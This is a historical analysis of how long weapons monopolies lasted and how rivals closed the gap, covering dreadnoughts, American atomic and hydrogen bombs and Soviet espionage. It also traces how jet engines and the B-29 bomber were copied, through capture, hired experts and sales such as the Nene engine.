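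Germany could also buy turbines from Charles Parsons, the British engineer who invented the marine steam turbine, and the German cruiser Lübeck went to sea with them in 1905. The German navy nevertheless gave Nassau piston engines, and the ship reached only about 20 knots. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval building programme, doubted that turbines suited heavy ships. Parsons also reportedly charged a royalty of a million marks for each engine. Germany's first turbine-driven battlecruiser, Von der Tann, entered service in September 1910 and its first turbine-driven battleship, Kaiser, in August 1912. If the British innovation was the combination of uniform guns and turbines, the fielding lag was 45 months if a battlecruiser counts and 68 months if it doesn't.

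Scholars disagree about why Germany caught up so soon. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) uses Nassau and its successors as an example of how easily a rival could once imitate an advanced weapon. Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, objected that Dreadnought was an "architectural" innovation, meaning a new arrangement of existing parts, and so easier to copy than a stealth fighter. The Gillis' reply in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, argues that many of the parts were barely ready. Turbines did not reach warships until the late 1890s, and in 1913 the Royal Navy was still choosing between fire-control systems, the instruments for aiming at long range. The Gillis add that architectural innovations are also hard to copy, because they disrupt a firm's existing know-how.

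The dates partly support each side. Germany already had guns, armour and hulls, and matched Dreadnought's quickly, as Farley's argument would predict. It took longer to adopt turbines, the newest component, although money and Tirpitz's doubts seem to have delayed them more than any lack of skill.

Germany also had to pay to widen the Kiel Canal, the short route between its Baltic and North Sea bases, because Nassau was 4.7 metres wider than the previous class and could not use it. Engineers finished the work in June 1914, so the German navy had dreadnoughts for nearly five years before it could move them freely between its two coasts.

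### The race in numbers

By 1914, Abbatiello notes, all the major navies measured their strength by counting dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers. When Britain went to war on 4 August, the two fleets had these ships in commission.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships | 20 | 13 |
| Battlecruisers | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 17 |

The British total includes Australia's battlecruiser but not two battleships that British yards had built for Turkey and the government seized that month. The German total leaves out a battleship commissioned in the last days of July. Counting it would hardly change the ratio.

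When Nassau entered service, Britain had four dreadnought battleships and three battlecruisers, a lead of six ships over Germany. By August 1914 the lead was twelve. Germany had ended the monopoly in under three years but had not reached parity after almost eight, and it is unclear whether Germany would have done so without the war.

In 1908 Tirpitz got the Reichstag to shorten the service life of Germany's battleships so that they would be replaced sooner, and German yards began building four capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) a year. He wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which strategists of the time thought would have an even chance in battle. Germany came very close to that ratio in battleships, with 13 to Britain's 20, but had only 59 per cent as many capital ships.

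British ministers prevented a closer result by spending more. In the winter of 1908–09 they learned that German firms were assembling materials for ships not due to start until April, and feared that Germany would finish them early. Asquith's government had been arguing over whether to order four or six capital ships that year, and eventually ordered eight. Germany did not speed up its building on anything like the predicted scale. Britain could afford the extra ships, though it was also introducing expensive social insurance. The cost of keeping up, which is central to the battlefleet chapter of Horowitz's book, was a greater obstacle for Germany than the technology, since Germany also had to pay for one of Europe's largest armies.

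Within about five years, new battleships outclassed Dreadnought itself. Britain adopted 13.5-inch guns in 1912 and 15-inch guns with Queen Elizabeth at the start of 1915. Germany's first battleship with 38 cm (15-inch) guns, Bayern, followed about 18 months later, in mid-1916. Britain thus had a series of short monopolies on particular improvements.

### Fisher's plunge, and when holding back pays

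Fisher's critics thought it odd at the time that Britain, which had the largest fleet, would build the ship that devalued it. Fisher replied that another country was about to build one, and that Britain had better do so first.

He also had a general method, which he called "plunging". A navy with a large lead should put off building a new type of ship until its rivals can no longer change their own designs, then answer with a ship 50 percent better. This works only for a country that can build faster than the others and has the money to do it. The Admiralty had followed a similar rule in the nineteenth century, for example by waiting for France to build the first seagoing ironclad.

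Dreadnought partly fits the method. Eight German battleships of the older type were under construction or on order when Fisher's committee met, and Germany finished all of them, the last in 1908. German yards laid down no battleships between the end of 1905 and June 1907, while Tirpitz's office worked out its reply. But a plunge ought to be followed quickly by more new ships, and the British waited for the trials. Some historians, including Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, argue that Fisher was more interested in battlecruisers than in battleships and was thinking of France and Russia at least as much as of Germany. If they are right, the time Germany took to match Dreadnought is a poor measure of whether his policy worked.

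In 2011, Leo Blanken, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, and the economist Jason Lepore formally modeled the case for holding back. They argue that a state that dominates with the present generation of weapons may do best to develop the next one more slowly than it could, because each new generation makes part of the leader's existing stock obsolete, and the leader has the most stock to lose.

Britain led Germany by about 25 older battleships, so before Dreadnought, Germany had to outbuild Britain by about 25 ships to draw level. If one new ship is worth v old ones, that number becomes 25/v new ships, plus the four that Britain finished before Germany had any. With v at 2 the total is 16.5 ships, and with v at 3 it is about 12. By this rough measure, Britain lost between a third and a half of its lead by releasing the design. If v had been 1.1, its lead would have grown to about 27 ships.

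Britain could have avoided that loss only until a rival built such a ship. Holding back makes most sense when the leader has a large stock of old weapons, the new one is much better, rivals would copy it quickly, and none of them is close to inventing it. Britain met the first three conditions in 1905 but probably not the last, because American and Japanese designs were already under way, and this supports Fisher's decision to build first. The counterargument is that Britain could have let a rival start first without falling behind for long. Michigan took 37 months to build. If Britain had kept a finished design ready and started work on the day the Americans laid their keel, at Dreadnought's pace it would have had its ship in service nearly two years before Michigan. In the meantime, Germany might have kept building battleships of the old type.

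Both sides of that argument rely on good information about rivals and assume that the leader can build a finished weapon in little more than a year. The American programme was public because Congress voted the money, but the Admiralty knew less about Japanese intentions, and a navy that waits for proof of a rival's plans may get it late. In *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, Blanken (2017) urged the United States to slow its own military research and development to keep dangerous rivals from rising. The parallel with Dreadnought is weaker for weapons that take ten or fifteen years to develop, because a government that has held back cannot then answer a rival with a 14-month crash programme.

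## How long did the American atomic and hydrogen bomb monopolies last?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. Almost nobody in Washington had expected the gap to be so short. The United States gained a second monopoly with the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful. That monopoly lasted nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test is counted as ending it.

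The fielding lag for the atomic bomb was longer than the test lag. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first test, but the Soviet air force did not drop an atomic bomb, even as a test, until October 1951. Burr (2009) writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. That puts the fielding lag at six to eight years. The Soviet Union did not reach parity in numbers until the late 1970s.

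The United States could easily have missed the end of its atomic monopoly, because the Air Force had begun regular air-sampling flights only in the spring of 1949. On 3 September a flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Stalin had wanted to keep it secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up their own programme.

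### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of when the monopoly would end, which ranged from two years to never. The forecasters' question was unusually easy because they had to consider only one likely rival and one weapon, which their own country had already built.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
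| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 1947 | 2 years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | at least 3 years late |
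| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | 4 years late |

In September 1945 Groves told the War Department that the American atomic monopoly would last about ten years. In October he told a House committee 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test became less accurate over time. According to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, its analysts estimated in October 1946 that the test would come between 1950 and 1953, and then moved their estimate towards 1953. Five days before the test, they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr found that they repeated this on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, when government scientists were already analysing dust from it. The agency's director told Congress that he had been wrong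 by only a few months, which is true only when measured from the earliest date he had thought possible.

Soviet scientists, by contrast, underestimated how long their bomb would take. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, first promised one for 1947. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, points out in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the test that shocked Washington was well behind the Soviet schedule.

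### Why the forecasts missed

Groves based his long estimate on industry, asking the companies that had built his plants how the Soviets would manage (Houghton 2014, *Industrial Hubris*). A DuPont official said that workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president thought that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant even if they had the basic plans, but they had a production reactor running by June 1948, less than three years after Hiroshima. A Union Carbide vice-president guessed that a uranium enrichment plant like his company's would take them at least ten years. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

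Groves's other reason was uranium. In a secret letter to the secretary of war in December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing it. He judged Soviet ore far inferior and thought it would probably stay in the ground unless the Soviets completely disregarded the cost. But in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, and by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. Gordin concludes that Groves correctly listed the obstacles the Soviets faced but left out Stalin, who could make a ruined country put a bomb ahead of food and housing.

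Secrecy made some forecasts less accurate. The Americans who knew most about the Manhattan Project tended to give the longest estimates. Most outside forecasters came closer to the truth because they had never heard of the uranium monopoly and so didn't factor it in. Gordin notes that forecasters seldom said what they meant by having the bomb. Some may have meant a first test, and others a stockpile or bombers able to reach American cities. Many predicted "five years" in 1945 and still predicted "five years" in 1948.

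Houghton calls Groves's error mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the same way. Steury similarly argues that American experience gave the CIA no valid timeline for the Soviet project. But the dates suggest that the timeline was quite good and that the CIA started it too late. The Americans took a little over 31 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. The Soviets took 32 months, from December 1946 to August 1949. In June 1947, CIA analysts calculated a worst case by assuming that the Soviets had just reached the stage of a small reactor and would continue at the American pace, which gave January 1950. The Soviet reactor had already been running for five months, so the right starting date would have given August 1949.

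That match is partly luck. The Soviets had a stolen design, but they also lost a long time to trouble with their first production reactor. The analysts could still have given their worst case more weight, because they had evidence that the Soviets were not short of uranium. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons a month of a purified metal to the Soviet Union. American industry made three to five tons of it a year, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much. The CIA calculated that the shipments could support far more uranium production than its estimate of Soviet reserves allowed, and decided to trust that estimate, which was based on pre-war geological surveys. The agency also reported in its 1948 estimate for Truman, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian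 Atomic Energy Project*, that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That was probably accurate, but it reflected an impatient schedule as much as a weak project.

### What the spies saved

The Soviet Union had early warning of the atomic bomb but made little use of it. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt heard the report's conclusions the same month. Soviet leaders did nothing with it because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. As late as May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more staff for the main laboratory. Stalin set up a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after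 Hiroshima, so the bomb's use did more to prompt it than nearly four years of secret reports.

The spies were more useful afterwards. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, described the plutonium bomb in detail. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a full plan in October 1945. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to copy the bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. In The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), two historians name Oscar Seborer as a fourth Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, though the files that would show what he passed on were still secret.

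Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union are between one and two years. Burr gives a year or two, citing Holloway's book. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave one to two years for Fuchs alone in a 1950 interview, reported in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. These are informed guesses, because nobody knows how many wrong turns Soviet physicists would have taken without the spies.

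The main reason to guess lower is that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In August 1945 its government did not know where its uranium would come from. Khariton and a colleague found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the mountains on the southern edge of the Soviet zone of Germany. In 1951 about half of the project's workforce was looking for uranium or mining it. If the uranium supply set the pace, a bomb design that arrived early could not be used until the plutonium was ready.

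Besides a bomb design, the stolen papers described how plutonium behaves, which Soviet scientists could not yet measure because they had none. Copying a bomb that had already worked also spared them the risk of a failed first test. But they could use the papers only because they were already good physicists. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any country's. Holloway thinks the Soviets would have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

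If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, they would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, a lag of 61 to 73 months. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz would then have been about right. The CIA's estimate, which was off by 46 months, would still have been off by 22 to 34 months. Espionage would therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the CIA's error.

### Four clocks for the hydrogen bomb

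Beria learned early that American scientists were considering a hydrogen bomb, and Fuchs sent more information in 1948. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one in 1949, but Beria was busy with the atomic bomb and did not act. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Stalin signed decrees to build a Soviet one before the end of February. The Americans had not yet demonstrated a hydrogen bomb, and their scientists did not know whether it would work.

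The American test of 1 November 1952 had a yield of about ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT). The device was the size of a small building, too large for any aircraft to carry. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb small enough for a bomber, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. Unlike the American design, its design could not be enlarged indefinitely. On 22 November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped a 1.6-megaton bomb whose design did not have this limit.

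| What counts | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with a large thermonuclear reaction | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months |
| First test usually called a hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| Test of a design that could grow to many megatons | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 months |
| Bomb of that design dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union first, by 6 months |

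The nine-month figure compares tests of two different kinds of bomb. If the limited Soviet bomb of 1953 counts, the lag should arguably be measured from a smaller American test in 1951, which gives 27 months. The 37-month figure compares similar tests and is the best single figure for the test lag.

The last row wrongly suggests a Soviet lead. In the first half of 1954, the Americans already had a few hydrogen bombs they could have dropped in a wartime emergency, but they had tested the designs on the ground or on barges. Soviet bomber units cannot have had a comparable bomb before the end of 1955, so they were at least a year and a half behind, and probably two years or more.

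The hydrogen bomb is also a better case of reinvention than the atomic bomb. In 1948 the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study it and showed Fuchs's information to only one. Andrei Sakharov, who devised the bomb tested in 1953, worked in the other. Soviet officials did not know how powerful the American test of 1952 had been and were not certain that it was thermonuclear. They detected the much larger American tests of spring 1954, which seem to have pushed them towards the final design. But when Kurchatov and others asked permission for the November 1955 test, they wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea. Holloway takes this as a sign that they had worked it out themselves, though he adds that their work was not wholly independent, because each side was racing the other.

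### Britain, France and China

| State | First atomic test | Years after the US | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | 8 November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 |

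British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, some of them at Los Alamos. Congress ended the partnership in 1946, and Britain decided the next year to build its own bomb. It tested one three years after the Soviet Union did, although its scientists had first-hand experience and the Soviets had only reports. Britain was short of money and its government was in much less of a hurry. China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, faster than any other country, and tested its hydrogen bomb before France did, although France had tested an atomic bomb four years before China. Gordin observes that no country has yet built its first atomic bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and often a good deal about how to make one, which saved them from some mistakes, but they all still had to obtain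 the fuel.

### What the monopoly bought

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. The government's declassified figures for the end of each year are 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. In the spring of 1947 officials of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that none was ready for use. A year later only about thirty bombers could carry one.

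Brow notes that American planners hoped the bomb would make up for Soviet superiority in troops. It also made rapid demobilisation look safe, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Planners were less confident about what the bomb would do in a war. In May 1949 a military committee under Hubert Harmon, an Air Force general, studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

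The monopoly also put less diplomatic pressure on the Soviets than James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had expected. Stalin expected such pressure too, and he refused concessions so that the Americans would not think threats worked. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. According to Holloway, Stalin's calm was real, since he thought another great war would come in twenty or thirty years and did not expect the Americans to attack before then.

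In June 1948, when only the United States had atomic weapons, Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. These planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence may well have known it. The western powers supplied the city by air for almost eleven months, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade. It may have helped deter him from shooting down the transport aircraft, but he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after World War II.

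The end of the monopoly may tell us more than the monopoly did.

  

Burr writes that having a bomb emboldened Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. That is plausible, though the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea also made the invasion look less risky. The Soviet test also helped produce NSC 68, an April 1950 American policy paper that called for massive military spending.

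The American advantage kept growing for years after the monopoly ended. Holloway describes a study by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which concluded that the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, according to the study, the United States had about 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

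Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Supporters of such a preventive war argued that the Soviets would eventually get the bomb, and that a war would be far worse afterwards. The urgency of their argument depended on when the Soviets were expected to get it. Someone who believed Groves's forecast of 15 to 20 years had no reason to hurry, and by the time the Soviet test proved him wrong, it was too late to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb.

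The debate over preventive war was loudest in 1950, after the monopoly had ended but while the Soviet Union still had almost no usable bombs. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his remarks. The Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. He was probably overconfident, since the CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and knew little about where the sites were. NSC 68 had already rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant and partly because an atomic attack would probably not force a surrender. On 1 September, Truman said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

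## By which routes did rivals obtain weapons they had not invented?

A state can obtain a weapon it did not invent by stealing the plans, capturing a specimen, recruiting or abducting people who know how to make it, buying it, or reinventing it. Soviet spies supplied the plans of a working atomic bomb, which probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In each case the state gets something from outside but has to supply the rest itself, which usually takes most of the time.

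| Route | What arrives | What the receiver must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Ideas, drawings and test results, occasionally an object | Scientists who can use them, materials, factories |
| Capture | An object, sometimes with its manuals | Drawings, knowledge of the materials, production methods |
| Émigré or conscripted experts | People with practical skill | Money, tools, materials and assistants |
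| Sale | Objects, often with drawings, machinery or training | Practice in production, and whatever the seller withholds |
| Independent reinvention | At most the news that the weapon is possible | Everything else |

In practice, rivals combined these routes. In 1967 thieves working for the Soviet Union stole a complete Sidewinder missile from a West German air base and sent it to Moscow by air freight. Orban, who cast Mehmed II's great gun, brought his skill to a court that already had metal, money and other gun founders. Rivals sometimes bought machines to make part of a weapon, such as the milling machines that Japanese and Norwegian firms sold the Soviet navy for its submarine propellers.

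Espionage has the most official estimates of any route. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) cites a 1985 CIA assessment that drew on classified Soviet documents. The agency believed that stolen Western technology helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s, and that it could shorten a well-advanced project by up to two years and an early-stage one by up to five. The CIA published these estimates while Washington was pressing its allies for tighter export controls.

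Digital theft can yield more than drawings, because Western companies' databases record design changes, test results and how engineers solved production problems, as Lewis (2014) notes in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*. He adds that these files became more valuable to China as its workers learned to build aircraft to Western standards in joint factories. Economists call the ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". Cheung and his co-authors think China was good at finding foreign technology from the 1950s to the 1990s but poor at turning it into products.

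### The jet engine, invented twice

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas turn a turbine, which drives the compressor. The escaping gas pushes the aircraft forward. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on such an engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry saw so little use for the engine that it did not keep the patent secret, and Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 rather than pay a £5 fee. Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, patented his own design in the mid-1930s, and the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel hired him in 1936. Both men had an engine running on a test stand in 1937.

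Whittle's published patent was available in Germany, and historians disagree about whether it influenced von Ohain, who said that he had started without it. Their engines differed enough to make his account believable. Heinkel's jet flew on 27 August 1939, and the first British jet flew 21 months later, on 15 May 1941. But the German Me 262 and the British Meteor both began operations in July 1944, at most weeks apart. Neither country had a useful monopoly or needed to steal anything from the other.

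The United States got the jet engine from its ally Britain, which in October 1941 sent General Electric one of Whittle's engines, a set of drawings and several of his engineers. The company already made turbosuperchargers, which also have turbines driven by hot exhaust gas. It had its own version of the engine running in about six months, and an American jet fighter flew within a year. This was the quickest transfer in the early history of the jet, and the only one in which an engine, drawings and engineers arrived together at a firm with closely related experience.

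### German engines and German engineers

In 1945 the Red Army captured German jet engines, research plants and scientists. According to The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*, the Soviet government told the Mikoyan-Gurevich and Yakovlev design bureaus to build fighters around the Jumo 004 and BMW 003 engines. Each bureau's fighter flew in April 1946. The engines were weak and wore out quickly, partly because wartime Germany had been short of the metals needed for heat-resistant steel. Soviet factories could copy the engines, but the copies kept the German designers' compromises.

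On 22 October 1946 Soviet officials put more than 2,000 German specialists, with their families, on trains to the Soviet Union. Many of the engine specialists went to a plant near Kuibyshev, on the Volga. A team there under Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had worked for Junkers, did much of the early work on the large turboprop that became the NK-12, the engine of the Tu-95 bomber. Another group, under the rocket engineer Helmut Gröttrup, went to an island in a lake north-west of Moscow.

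Soviet officials used Gröttrup's group sparingly. They asked for reports and designs but kept the Germans away from the main Soviet rocket teams, and they sent most of them home in the early 1950s. Soviet engineers had already worked beside the same specialists in Germany for more than a year, and in October 1948 they successfully launched their copy of the V-2 missile. Historians generally think the Germans helped most in those first years. The United States took about 1,600 German specialists, including von Ohain, and let some of them run whole projects. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how much time either country saved.

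Rivals sometimes combined captured technology from different countries in the same experiment. In May 1947 a captured American B-29 carried a German-designed rocket plane to high altitude, and a German test pilot, Wolfgang Ziese, flew it at an estimated 93 per cent of the speed of sound.

### The Nene and the MiG-15

In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered 20 Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent jet engines from Britain. The Nene, with 5,000 pounds of thrust, was far more powerful than anything the Soviet Union had. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years. The Air Ministry replied that Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. Clement Attlee's government, which was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber, approved the sale. Hansard (1951)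 records the supply minister telling Parliament that Britain had sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents in 1947, by which time the engines were off the secret list.

The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* reports that the Soviet buyers received technical documentation along with the engines. According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, an article on an aviation hobby site, the fighter designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist toured seven British manufacturers in December 1946. Klimov stayed until February.

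Soviet engineers drew up the Derwent and analysed its materials fairly quickly. They had more trouble matching Nimonic 80, the nickel-chromium alloy that Rolls-Royce used in the hottest parts of the engine. The first Derwent copy ran on 31 December 1947. Copies of the Nene were in the first production MiG-15 fighters about 18 months after the first shipment arrived, half the shortest time Bevin had feared it would take.

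Soviet pilots took the MiG-15 into combat over Korea on 1 November 1950. It was about 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C jets already there, and it could attack B-29 bombers from heights that most American fighters could not reach. The US Air Force sent for the F-86, which first met MiGs on 17 December, so the Americans went without a comparable fighter in Korea for less than seven weeks. The Americans remained outnumbered for much longer. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg told a closed Senate hearing that the MiG-15's engine, a Soviet version of an existing design, was superior to any American jet engine of the time.

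According to Smithsonian magazine, the MiG would never have had a realistic chance of controlling the air over Korea without the British engine. That is probably right for 1950, but the benefit was temporary. In the early 1950s the United States tried to stop Britain exporting the Comet airliner because spies might copy its newer Rolls-Royce engine, the Avon. On May Day 1954 Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with engines of the same general type, apparently more powerful, that Soviet engineers had designed themselves. Soviet design bureaus were testing engines with at least the Nene's thrust by about 1950 or 1951. This suggests the sale saved perhaps one to two years, though by then the designers had also had the Nene to learn from.

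### Why China could not copy the Spey

In 1956 Chinese workers began to make the WP-5, a version of the Nene's Soviet descendant, using Soviet blueprints and help. The British design had reached two other countries in about nine years. China's next attempt to produce a Rolls-Royce engine took nearly three decades.

In 1975 the Xi'an Aero-Engine Company signed a licence to make the Spey, the turbofan jet engine that powered British F-4 Phantoms. According to Cheung and colleagues, the company received sophisticated lathes and milling machines, new test equipment, and short training in Britain for 400 engineers and workers. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits. It kept the British advisers out of its factory, and Chinese engineers visited them in their hotels to ask questions. The advisers said the Chinese could master the engine only by building it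 in series, but their hosts believed they could copy it by taking a few samples apart.

In 1996 a Chinese company formed a joint venture with Rolls-Royce to make turbine blades and other parts for civil engines. Rolls-Royce sold China 90 reconditioned Spey jet engines in 2001, and in 2003 China certified its own version, the WS-9, which went into series production late in that decade. Western and Russian companies could develop a new generation of engine in less time than China took to produce its version of the Spey.

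The hardest parts of a modern fighter engine to copy are in the hot section, where the fuel burns and the first turbine blades spin. The gas reaching those blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal. Each blade pulls outward with a force of several tons, and hot metal under load slowly stretches, a process called creep. A blade that stretches too far hits the casing. Manufacturers slow creep by growing each blade as a single crystal, because metal creeps more easily along the boundaries between crystals. They also cast fine passages inside the blades for cooling air and coat them with ceramic.

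A laboratory can measure a captured turbine blade's shape, chemical composition and crystal structure, but it cannot find out how fast the maker drew the mould out of the furnace, what went into the ceramic core that formed the cooling passages, or how many blades failed inspection. The Nene engine ran hundreds of degrees cooler and its blades were solid, so an engineer could learn much more of what mattered from a sample.

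Much of the missing knowledge is tacit and comes only with practice. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and found none that had succeeded from published papers alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built such a laser. The smith on Tanegashima had the same problem with the breech of his first gun.

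Even the original makers may not know everything that matters. Around 2000 the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had stopped making Fogbank about ten years earlier, and most of the workers had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from the records, but the product was not good enough. They eventually found that the original makers had unknowingly relied on an essential impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification was removing.

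China's experience with the Spey is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it seems, because China also neglected its engine industry. From the 1960s its leaders put nuclear weapons and missiles first, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted factories and training. Over 20 years the state spent 150 million yuan on the WP-6, its main fighter engine, about 5 per cent of the cost of a comparable Western programme. The Soviet engineers who copied the Nene had Stalin's backing and an industry that had built tens of thousands of aircraft engines. Money alone would not have been enough for China, however, because dismantling a few engines does not teach anyone how to mass-produce them.

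Engines remained harder to copy than airframes into this century. Russia let China assemble 200 Su-27 fighters from kits, and partway through the contract China unveiled its own version, the J-11. China could copy the airframe but kept buying Russian engines in large numbers. It did not publicly show its most advanced fighter, the J-20, with Chinese engines until about 2021.

### A bomber copied part by part

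The Soviet Union asked the United States for B-29 bombers during the Second World War and got none. On 29 July 1944 a B-29 named *Ramp Tramp* made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed intact that year and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union interned the crews because it was not yet at war with Japan. It also kept the aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes what happened to them.

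Soviet test pilots began flying the B-29 *Ramp Tramp* in January 1945. On 22 June Stalin ordered an exact copy, later called the Tu-4, and put Andrei Tupolev in charge. He also cancelled a long-range bomber that Tupolev was already designing, though Tupolev thought it could be better than the copy. Stalin wanted no changes to the B-29 because he reasoned that one would lead to others and slow the work. The workers dismantled one B-29, kept a second on the ground for reference and went on flying the third.

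To copy the American B-29 bomber, Soviet engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. Tupolev had 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes working on the project, and managers had to explain missed deadlines to Beria, the secret police chief. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that the first aircraft rolled out on 28 February 1947 and first flew on 19 May, 23 months after Stalin's order.

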